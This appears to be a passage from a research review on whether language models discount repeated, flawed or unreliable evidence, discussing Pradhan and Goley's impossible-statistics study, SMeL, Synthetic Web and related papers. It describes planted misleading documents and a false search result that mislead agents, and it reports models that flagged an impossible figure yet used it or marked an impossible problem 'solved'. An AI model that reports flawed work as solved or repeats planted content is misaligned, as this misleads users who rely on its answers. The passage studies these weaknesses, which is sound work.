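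Ten versions of one argument contain no more evidence than the original, so this looks like a serious failure, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the quality of the text. The different documents were paragraphs scraped from the web, and about three quarters of the dataset's documents are rated "weak". One paragraph listed as evidence against the diamond industry is a bibliography entry. The paraphrases came from a GPT-4o model, which may have stated the argument more plainly than the original page did. Having the same model rewrite the different documents too would show how much of the gap comes from repetition.

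The effect of repetition shrank when the model started with one document on each side. Order had a small effect, with Llama 3.1 70B 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that agreed with that answer came first. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in summarisers in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* Even the best systems they tested, which included GPT-4, were too sensitive to the order of film reviews or trials and not sensitive enough to the balance between positive and negative ones. An evaluator can average out the effect of order by running every test in several orders, but that doesn't help a user who sees one answer.

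Naphade also finds that larger models respond less to documents, but this needs checking. The paper gives Llama 3.1 70B's average shift in the probability of "yes" as 0.0074. That is almost exactly the difference between its average probability before reading (0.681) and after (0.688), so shifts in opposite directions have probably cancelled out. The model reversed its answer on 12% of the questions. Counting changes one question at a time avoids this cancellation.

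Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a cleaner test of whether the number of reports affects what a model accepts. They used false claims about invented people, so the models had no training knowledge to draw on. With one news report, Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims and phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. A note explaining that all three were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it.

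The newest models can do better than follow or ignore such a note. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models reports that were each right 65% of the time and told them how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the right answer could be calculated. Each independent report in favour multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the odds start even, one report gives a probability of 65% and three independent reports give 86%, but three copies of one report still give 65%.

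At one intermediate level of dependence, three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, which is the weight Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64, and it counted three pure copies as 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, so the difference may come from the setting as much as the model. Telling models to count each source only once was a poor remedy, because Opus and Sol followed the instruction even when reports from the same source were independent, and became less accurate in those cases.

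The test by Shao and colleagues shows that a model can discount repetition, but because they supplied every number, it doesn't show whether the model would notice that three web pages share an origin.

### Replacing the evidence

In a replacement test, the evaluator swaps the evidence for a text with the opposite finding. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes such tests on COVID-19 claims and news rumours, in which five models often reversed their verdicts. In its experiments on health questions, nearly all answers matched the established ones when the prompt included helpful documents, but documents written to mislead could reduce agreement to nearly zero.

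These models did well if the only aim is for answers to depend on the evidence supplied. But because they followed the documents, they also repeated dangerous advice when the documents contained it. A high rate of changed answers can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the documents are right. The exception is when the request is simply to report what a document contains, since the answer should then match the document even if it is wrong.

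Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured the two cases separately. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Each question came in 13 versions: one with no hint, four with a single hint from a user or a document, and eight with a hint from each. Each hint was either right or wrong, and user and document hints had the same wording.

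Documents influenced answers more than users did in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. The preference was mild (users had about 0.9 times the influence of documents on average) and almost vanished when the hints were tailored to the question. More importantly, when a model's own answer was wrong and a hint was right, it accepted the correction 78 to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When its own answer was right and the hint was wrong, it kept its answer only 31 to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues call models with this pattern "impressionable".

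They call a model "selective" if it accepts right hints at least half the time and rejects wrong ones at least half the time. That bar is too low, because a model that followed hints at random half the time would meet it. A better measure is the gap between how often a model accepts a right hint and how often it gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Before extra training, Qwen3 8B accepted 92% of corrections and gave up 82% of its right answers, a gap of 10 points. After training on all 13 versions, the figures were 65% and 33%, a gap of 32 points. The training made the model less likely to follow either kind of hint, but better at telling them apart.

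Even that gap doesn't measure source criticism, because nothing marked the wrong hints as less reliable than the right ones. A model could only compare a hint with what it already knew or could work out. Someone who asks about a new drug trial needs a system that can find the flaw in a study it has never seen, and testing for that requires varying the quality of the evidence.

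## Testing whether flawed evidence is given less weight

Pradhan and Goley ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and varied only one source's evidence. A system that merely recombines text should treat an impossible statistic much like a sound one if the two read alike.

In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a software company's retention rate, the share of customers who stay. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, one of the company's customers puts it at 80%, and the firm's own analyst gets 49%. In other versions, the analyst's figure is high and the others are low. The model acts as the firm's assistant and must reply with a single estimate and a short explanation. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a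 county.

The analyst is the focal source, the one whose message changes. It comes in six forms, shown here for a retention estimate of 75%.

| Form | What the analyst adds to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 72 to 78% |
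| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97 to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from an analysis that doesn't fit the question |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms, with a measure of how well the model fits |

Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed, which had a conflict of interest, and whether the chat mentioned the boss's seniority. In all, each scenario had 2,304 versions, and each model answered each version 20 times. The main comparison covers Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Extra runs, such as the same models with reasoning switched off, bring the total to more than a million trials.

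### How impossible are the impossible statistics?

The retention interval is a real impossibility, and anyone can check it from the message alone. For a share p measured on n accounts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points

The 95% interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of about 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow. Its width is 0.06 points, equivalent to about one and a half of the 2,400 accounts. An interval that narrow would require about eight million accounts.

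The marketing flaw is much less convincing. The analyst compares 14 advertising regions and reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual split with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. But the message doesn't mention such a test. It reports a return of 4.2 dollars per dollar spent, with an interval of 3.1 to 5.3. If the analyst had used an ordinary t-test across the 14 regions to test whether the campaign broke even, that interval would imply a p-value of about 0.00004. The supposedly impossible 0.00003 fits this much better than the 0.006 in the valid version.

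In the disease scenario, the flawed message reports a correlation of 0.97 and the valid one reports 0.71. Sewage samples and clinic records are both noisy, and Pradhan and Goley calculate that this noise limits the correlation between them to about 0.75. But they also put the highest published correlations at about 0.87, so 0.75 cannot be a strict limit. A value of 0.97 is suspicious but, unlike the retention interval, it isn't impossible.

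### Finding the flaw when it stands alone

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise these flaws at all by showing them the analyst's message by itself. The prompt told the model to act as a statistical reviewer and asked for any issues. Because every model criticised every message, including the sound ones, Pradhan and Goley counted a flaw as recognised only when the review named it specifically.

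| Model | Retention interval | Disease correlation | Marketing p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 93% | 1% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 20% | 23% |

All six models could therefore find the retention flaw, and Opus even calculated the interval that 2,400 accounts should give. The disease column is weaker evidence of skill, because a reviewer who objects to everything would also object to a correlation of 0.97. The models rarely caught the marketing flaw, which is understandable, so a model that gives that p-value full weight in the chat is not ignoring a flaw it knows about.

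### Measuring the pull of one source

Pradhan and Goley measure reliance on the analyst with the Source Preference Index:

index = (estimate − mean of the other sources) / (analyst's value − mean of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model gave the average of the other three sources, and 1 means it gave the analyst's figure. If the others average 82%, the analyst's figure is 49%, and the model gives 53.5%, the index is (53.5 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.86. The model has moved 86% of the way from the average to the analyst's figure.

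The cleanest comparison is between threads in which the analyst disagrees with everyone else. Averaged over the six models and three scenarios, the index was roughly 0.11 for a bare claim, 0.39 for a claim with a sound method, 0.56 when valid statistics were added to the method, and 0.51 when impossible statistics were added instead. These averages are approximate because they combine results from different parts of the paper. Adding impossible statistics raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

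Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics. By that standard, the index should have been 0.39. One could argue that impossible statistics deserve even less credit, since an impossible interval suggests that the analyst made a serious mistake or invented the result, and either would be a reason to doubt the 49% too.

By contrast, the models gave the analyst's claim little more weight when an unsuitable method supported it than when nothing did. Pradhan and Goley attribute this to style, arguing that the models respond to text that sounds like competent analysis for the topic and never check the numbers. But a critical reader would also give less weight to a method that doesn't fit the question, so the experiment does not show whether the models were responding to style or judging the method.

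Disclosing conflicts of interest hardly changed the index (by 0.018 on average), but the disclosures were hints that a person could miss, such as an agency's plan to ask for double its fee.

### The average hides a partial success

The 74% combines three flaws of very different quality. An appendix breaks the results down by scenario, using a different measure. For each source, Pradhan and Goley calculated how far the average estimate moves when that source switches between its high and its low figure. They then expressed the analyst's effect as a share of all four. Equal treatment would give the analyst 25%. These are the shares in the retention scenario:

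| Model | Bare claim | Sound method | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 29% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 17% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20% | 33% | 44% | 40% |

The impossible interval was the clearest flaw, and every model could find it. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the three strongest models, gave it almost no credit, which meets the paper's standard for a rational reader. The other three gave it between half and two thirds of the credit they gave a valid interval. None of the three strongest models trusted the analyst less than if there had been no interval.

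The high average comes from the other two scenarios, where the analyst's share was at least as large with the flawed statistics as with the valid ones for every model. This is unsurprising in the marketing scenario, so the disease scenario is stronger evidence for Pradhan and Goley's claim. There, 96% of Opus's reviews included an objection to the suspicious correlation of 0.97, but in the chat the analyst's share rose from 75% with the valid correlation to 84% with the suspicious one.

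In a second experiment, the models were asked to name the most credible source instead of giving a number. In the retention scenario, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one. When asked for the least credible source, it never named the analyst with the valid interval, but did so 31% of the time with the impossible one. Asking about credibility may prompt more scrutiny than asking for an estimate. However, OLMo chose the analyst as most credible 98% of the time with the valid interval and 99% with the impossible one.

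### Noticing the flaw and using the figure anyway

Five of the models write out their reasoning before answering, and Pradhan and Goley had a model judge label that reasoning. (GPT-5.4's reasoning is not available to users.) In the retention scenario, the models questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of their reasoning texts, although they had found it at least 95% of the time when it was presented in isolation. In 48 to 77% of the texts that questioned it, depending on the model, the model went on to endorse the analyst.

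In one thread, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" and wrote that "something seems off". It then gave the analyst "significant weight" and suggested an estimate of 52 to 55%, whose midpoint is the 53.5% in the worked example. Qwen considered whether there might be a reporting error, continued "assuming it's correct", and adopted the analyst's 75%.

These rates are rough. When one of the researchers labelled 100 reasoning texts by hand, the judge found questioning in 21 and the researcher in 24, but both found it in only 13 (a kappa of 0.46). Reasoning texts are also an incomplete record of what affects an answer. Opus questioned the interval in only 15% of them, yet the interval clearly reduced the analyst's influence.

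Models are also more likely to criticise other kinds of error when the prompt tells them to look for errors. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), GPT-4o criticised a false premise in only 11% of cases without that instruction, and models in general did much better with it.

### Did the checklist help?

If models can recognize flawed evidence but don't do so by default, an instruction might prompt them to. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. Asking models to think critically had almost no effect. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered most models' trust in the impossible ones. The most specific addition was a checklist. The model had to check whether the reported precision fit the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known upper limits, and whether the method suited the study, and then give less weight to sources that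 failed.

The researchers conclude that no prompt produced "selective discernment", because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones, but their figures support a more favourable reading. The table gives the index for valid and impossible statistics, with and without the checklist.

| Model | Valid / impossible, no checklist | Gap | Valid / impossible, with checklist | Gap |
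|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.11 |

The gap widened for all six models, with the average rising from 0.04 to 0.18. In signal detection terms, Pradhan and Goley examined the criterion (overall doubt), whereas the gap is closer to sensitivity (telling good evidence from bad). The checklist changed both. GPT-5.4 comes close to the selective response they were looking for, since its index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. Haiku strictly meets their standard, but only because its index for impossible statistics fell by a trivial 0.01.

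Some of the lost trust in valid statistics may have been justified. A model applying the checklist literally could flag an interval of 72 to 78% as too wide for 2,400 accounts, or a p-value of 0.006 as inconsistent with the interval next to it.

The improvement came with a drawback, because the checklist also moved Sonnet much closer to three sources who offered no method, even when the analyst's work was sound. The scenarios have no true answer, so they can't show whether an index of 0.42 is better than one of 0.72. The checklist also raised Qwen's and OLMo's trust in the impossible statistics, though by less than it raised their trust in the valid ones.

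Small differences in these figures deserve little weight because the paper gives no error margins for them, and an appendix reports a gap of 0.03 or less for Sonnet without the checklist, compared with 0.08 here. Pradhan and Goley also stress that the checklist is unrealistic, because it names the kinds of flaw they had planted. The checklist results show that the stronger models can apply a check they have been given while they combine sources, but not whether they would think of the right check for an unfamiliar flaw.

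### Looking inside two of the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of the flaw inside Qwen and OLMo. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, averaged them separately for threads with valid and impossible statistics, and took the direction from the valid average to the impossible one. This direction serves as a detector, called a probe. If the activations for new threads with impossible statistics lie further along it than those for valid threads, the model carries some information about the flaw. A probe that works only for retention may just be detecting the digits of 74.97, so a stricter version of the test builds the probe in one scenario and applies it in another.

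A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random flawed thread above a random sound one, so guessing scores 50%. Probes for an unsuitable method transferred well between scenarios, scoring 83% for Qwen and 92% for OLMo. Probes for impossible statistics scored 52% and 56%, but 87% and 88% when the models saw only the analyst's message. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models represent the flaw when they see the message alone and suppress that representation when they combine sources.

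The measurements don't fully support that inference. The 87% and 88% scores count a consistently wrong probe as a success because its output could be reversed. For example, a probe built on Qwen's retention messages ranked the disease messages correctly only 26% of the time, which counts as 74%. A general signal for "this number can't be right" would not change direction between topics. The probes may instead respond to long strings of decimals, which appear in the flawed retention and marketing messages but not in the flawed disease messages. The information was also still present in the full thread, where OLMo's probe scored 99.5% when built and tested within the retention scenario, though it too may have been responding to the digits.

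Another method, causal tracing, measures which parts of a text drive the answer. The researchers scrambled the analyst's evidence with random noise, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and recorded how far the estimate recovered. In Qwen, the recovery was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics, which matches Qwen's behaviour, where the index was 0.24 for both. The researchers made the model answer without reasoning in this test, so the results can't show what longer reasoning might correct. In the main experiment, though, switching reasoning on or off made little difference to how well models distinguished valid from impossible statistics.

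All of this concerns two open-weight models. Outsiders cannot access the activations of Opus, Sonnet or GPT-5.4, the three models that gave no extra weight to the impossible retention interval.

### Evidence from newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and no one appears to have directly replicated the results on their successors. Studies from autumn 2026 separate noticing a flaw from acting on it, but they use other kinds of flaw.

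Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*. One problem in each pair is sound, and the other contains a figure or assumption that makes it physically impossible. The prompt contained no warning about the flaws, and each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Haiku 4.5, the only model that also took part in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, rejected two, but it also struggled with the sound problems.

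Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported "solved". In one problem, a gauge reading contradicts the laws of mechanics. Fable 5.1 pointed this out, set the reading aside and solved the rest. Yang and Wang count this as a failure because software that reads only the word "solved" would miss the warning. But it is a rather good response to bad evidence, since the faulty figure did not influence the answer. The older Opus 4.8 behaved more like the models in the retention scenario. In five of the eight replies where it noted a flaw without rejecting the problem, it still calculated results for a state that cannot exist.

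Yang and Wang's (2026) follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found a sharper split between judging and acting. Its problems placed loads on steel beams that were a known amount above or below the point of collapse. Opus 5 solved all 20 of the possible problems and could calculate the collapse load precisely, but it rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. Part of the problem was an unstated assumption about the beam's support, but Opus 5 still rejected only four when the assumption was stated. On a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible one when asked only whether the load was feasible, including designs it accepted when asked for a full answer. This closely resembles the difference between reviewing the analyst's message and using it in an estimate.

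The newest models in that study did not have this weakness. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks in the main tests, some of them only 0.01% beyond the limit, and raised no false alarms on 70 possible ones. An engineering problem with one impossible figure is simpler than four sources that disagree, because the model has no conflicting evidence to weigh. But the result makes it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to act on a flaw unless someone points it out.

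Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) include conflicting sources in *What Counts as Evidence?* They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which, for instance, two observers disagree about where an object is. In the key comparison, one observer has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices followed the better one.

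| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Among models with nearly perfect recognition, influence ranged from none to complete. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, two generations of OpenAI model, were near opposite ends of that range. The quality of the current evidence had much less effect. When a report lacked part of the label identifying the object, choices changed by no more than about 15 points in any model, and by 5 points in GPT-6 Sol. However, an incomplete label is a mild defect, and no scenario contained an impossible number.

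Instructions also helped two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other, and a rule about how to weigh the evidence then raised it to about 65 points in both. A smaller Qwen model responded to neither. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in other small open-weight models, which followed the more recent source more consistently than they followed the one without a warning about missing or corrupted data.

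### Could training close the gap?

Pradhan and Goley suspect that training is the cause, since a model seldom gains anything by checking published statistics, which are nearly always consistent with one another. They tested OLMo 3 after each of four stages of later training and found that the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest training models on data in which some of the evidence is invalid and the model has to verify it.

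No one seems to have directly tested whether models give flawed evidence less weight, but Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model to weigh real biological evidence. They gave it up to 16 experimental results, such as the effect of related drugs on a gene, and it estimated the probability that a further experiment would support a hypothesis. They scored it by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better. Both models could rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but their probabilities were badly off.

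The researchers trained three versions of a much smaller open-weight model, two on this score and one on a related measure called cross-entropy. The cross-entropy version did best, reaching 0.177. When they left one field of biology out of its training, its probabilities in that field were still about the right size, but it lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad. If the same holds for flawed statistics, training a model on impossible intervals might make it more cautious in general without teaching it to recognise an impossible correlation.

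### Running a fairer version

Anyone who repeats the retention experiment on a current system should choose flaws that can be shown from the numbers in the text, and have a statistician confirm that the valid version passes the same check. Testing several flaws per subject is better than testing one, and the results for each flaw should be reported separately.

The insomnia case needs three versions of Source B, the study that reports a gain of 30 minutes: one without an interval, one with a believable interval of 23 to 37, and one with an impossible interval of 29.97 to 30.03. Suppose a system that also has Source A, which reports a gain of 9 minutes, gives average estimates of 15, 18 and 16 minutes for the three versions, in that order. The impossible interval raised the estimate by 1 minute, a third of the 3 minutes added by the believable one. A system that gave the impossible interval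 no credit would estimate 15 minutes or less for the third version.

The evaluator should also collect an answer in prose, because a single number cannot include a warning, and asking only for a number forces a choice that a model might otherwise avoid. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), the most common failure was not committing to a main conclusion. A reply that estimates 16 minutes and adds that Source B's interval cannot be right is more useful to a reader than the estimate alone.

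## Testing whether unreliable sources are recognised and set aside

The impossible statistics that Pradhan and Goley planted were visible in the text, but a false source may have no such flaw. Suppose someone had made up Source B, the insomnia study, but had given it a placebo group and a believable interval of 23 to 37 minutes. A reader could find the problem only by looking outside the study to see who published it, whether anyone else reports the same result, and whether the journal has withdrawn it.

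### Good and bad publishers side by side

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote each document in the style of a particular publisher, which was identified by a web address. In one pair, an Encyclopaedia Britannica article gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a worried mother in a fanfiction.net story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. Because the agency doesn't exist, a model can't know the budget from training and has to go by the publisher and the style.

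The other reliable publishers were the New York Times and Wikipedia. The unreliable ones were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, and rambling tracts with no named author. Every prompt told the model to discard less trustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

- answer a question from a single unreliable document, where the right response is "I don't know"
- answer a question on which a reliable and an unreliable document disagree
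- write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with a fact that the other lacks

Another language model graded the summaries by listing the facts each document shared with the summary. A summary failed if the list included the unreliable document's own fact. The table gives failure rates averaged from the paper's results, with 4chan, fan fiction and the anonymous tracts in the first three columns.

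| Model | Unreliable source alone | Sources disagree | Summary | Summary, with Reddit as the unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 17% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 7% | 10% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 3% | 31% | 73% |
| o3 | over 99% | 6% | 48% | 73% |

When the sources disagreed, o3 nearly always chose the reliable one, so it could tell them apart. But when only the unreliable source gave a figure, o3 repeated it almost every time, despite the instruction to abstain. In the summary task, too, nothing contradicted the unreliable source's fact. An unreliable source therefore seems to do the most damage when no reliable source covers the same point.

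Recognising that a source was unreliable did not always prevent its use in the summary. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing to be used only if another source confirmed it. Its summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Some of the grading is harsh. Reddit has many jokes and errors but also plenty of accurate information, and Ahdritz and Kleiman class it as "potentially trustworthy". Using a fact from Reddit is a much smaller fault than using one from a short story. A summary that said "a Reddit user claims" would also fail, because the grader checks only whether the fact appears.

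Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the task with real news articles, pairing Reuters with unreliable sites and inserting a contradictory detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Abstaining counts as a failure whenever the sources disagree. Gemini failed 24% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it hardly ever gave the unreliable site's version. In one such reply it wrote that Reuters was more trustworthy, so its refusal to choose was overcautious rather than credulous.

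### Ratings that models don't apply

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) set a harder test than choosing between an encyclopaedia and fan fiction. They used 132 real news sites, with reliability scores that combine several published ratings. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that one of the sites gave a figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and recorded how far the model's answer moved.

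Across 13 models, up to GPT-5, and nearly 670,000 trials, a site's reliability made almost no difference to how far models moved toward its claims. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, models moved further toward it for the more reliable site in 51 to 52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A site's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false claims but no better at distinguishing between sites.

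When asked to rate the sites, the models gave ratings that correlated moderately with the published scores (0.41), so they had some information about the sites' reliability. Even with that instruction, the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

The design dilutes the effect being tested, because in more than a third of the trials the model already had the right answer, and a newspaper's reputation should not have changed it. The site's reputation could still have helped in the remaining trials, nearly two thirds of the total.

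*Whose Facts Win?* found much clearer preferences. Its 13 open-weight models had to choose between conflicting tables about invented people, places and organisations. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media accounts. The two results are compatible, because a government agency and an anonymous account differ more than two news sites do, and the models could not have already learned answers about invented subjects.

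### Corroboration or repetition

A second source adds evidence only if it got its information independently. *Whose Facts Win?* separates independent support from repetition by setting a table from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, which appeared in three forms. It reports the average change in the probability of the models' answers, compared with showing the social media table once under one account.

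| How the social media table appeared | Accounts behind it | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Printed twice, under two accounts | 2 | 34 points |
| Printed twice, under one account | 1 | 30 points |
| Printed once, naming both accounts | 2 | 6 points |

A critical reader would give the second row no extra weight and would treat the first and third rows alike. The models did nearly the opposite. Printing the table twice made them all favour social media over the government agency, even though the repetition added no new source. Telling the models to disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. Training a small model to give the same answer with and without repetition cut the effect by up to 79%.

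The experiment recorded only the probability of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering, unlike the newer models that correctly discounted copies in the test by Shao and colleagues.

### One false article in an artificial web

Unlike a model with two documents in its prompt, a search agent can look for more evidence. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four closed collections of web pages to test whether agents do. GPT-5 wrote 15,476 articles for 77 invented websites, about 43% of which were unreliable by design. The researchers kept 587 questions after removing any that GPT-5 could answer without searching.

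An agent could search for up to 100 rounds and open any article in the results. In the ordinary version, the results depended only on relevance. In the other, the researchers added one false article at the top of the first set of results and left everything else in place.

One question is about the maximum fine for using an unlicensed software agent in financial markets. At least four articles on different sites give $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an unpublished review that doesn't exist, and attributes the lower figure to an abandoned draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read that article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

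| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, one false article added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure covers 5,870 attempts, so chance can't explain the drops. But the last two rows suggest that something besides judgement affected the scores. Although o4-mini handled contradictions best in the SMeL Test, it got almost nothing right here, even without a false article. Perhaps it couldn't use the search tools properly. GPT-5 also missed a third of the questions under ordinary search, so finding and combining information is part of the difficulty.

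The added article barely changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page views without it and 6.61 with it. Shah and Ozgur conclude that agents rarely search more when sources conflict. An average is a crude measure of this, because an agent that stops after the first article never discovers a conflict, and one that routinely reads six may already have enough evidence.

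The logs allow a better measure of corroboration. For each attempt, an evaluator can check whether the agent opened another article on the disputed point after reading the false one, whether that article disagreed, and which figure the agent then gave. This separates failure to check another source from failure to choose the right figure after checking. In the example of the fine, GPT-4o never checked another source, while GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. Telling agents to search more would help only with the failure to check.

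#### Could people do it?

Shah and Ozgur had people answer 50 questions from one of the four collections with the same search tool. The participants were right 98% of the time with ordinary search and 93% with the false article. This check is valuable because it shows that the questions were possible to answer.

The comparison still favours the people. The same annotator answered each question under both conditions and could have remembered the earlier answer. The researchers also told the annotators that the whole world was invented and that every source might be unreliable. The models' prompt had a milder warning to be sceptical and compare sources, although Shah and Ozgur describe it as free of special instructions on source criticism. Because 93% of 50 is not a whole number, the scoring must have involved more than one simple verdict per question. With 50 answers, the 95% interval around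 93% would run from roughly 82% to 97%. None of this comes close to accounting for the 75-point gap, but the human figure needs a larger study with different people in each condition.

#### Is the majority always right?

The main clue in this artificial web is that true facts appear in several articles and the false one appears in only one. On the real web, a genuine correction can also appear in only one article. A newspaper that discovers a mistake in a widely repeated figure will at first be the only one to report it, and will explain why the others are wrong, just as the false article does. The right reason to distrust the false article is that nobody can find the review it cites. A test in which the majority is always right can't show whether an agent checked the evidence or merely counted articles.

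The text is also artificial because one model wrote both the reliable and the unreliable articles. This probably removed many of the differences in style and care that help people judge sources on the real web. It may also have removed misleading cues, such as a professional layout on an unreliable site.

### Newer models and planted pages

All six models tested in the artificial web came from OpenAI, and developers have since replaced them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 later models with real Google results, to which they added pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted how often the agent recommended it. The 44 requests concerned health, finance, law and consumer technology.

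Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the planted recommendation, GPT-5.4 mini made it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash made it in 31.4%. So the collapse seen in the artificial web is not inevitable for every search agent. The tasks aren't equivalent, however, because an agent can refuse to recommend an unfamiliar brand without working out which of two claims is true.

Low rates can also have different causes. Sonnet often pointed out that the planted pages might be coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini ran few searches, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. Ignoring search results protects a model against false pages, but it would also make the model miss recent information, such as the results of a new drug trial.

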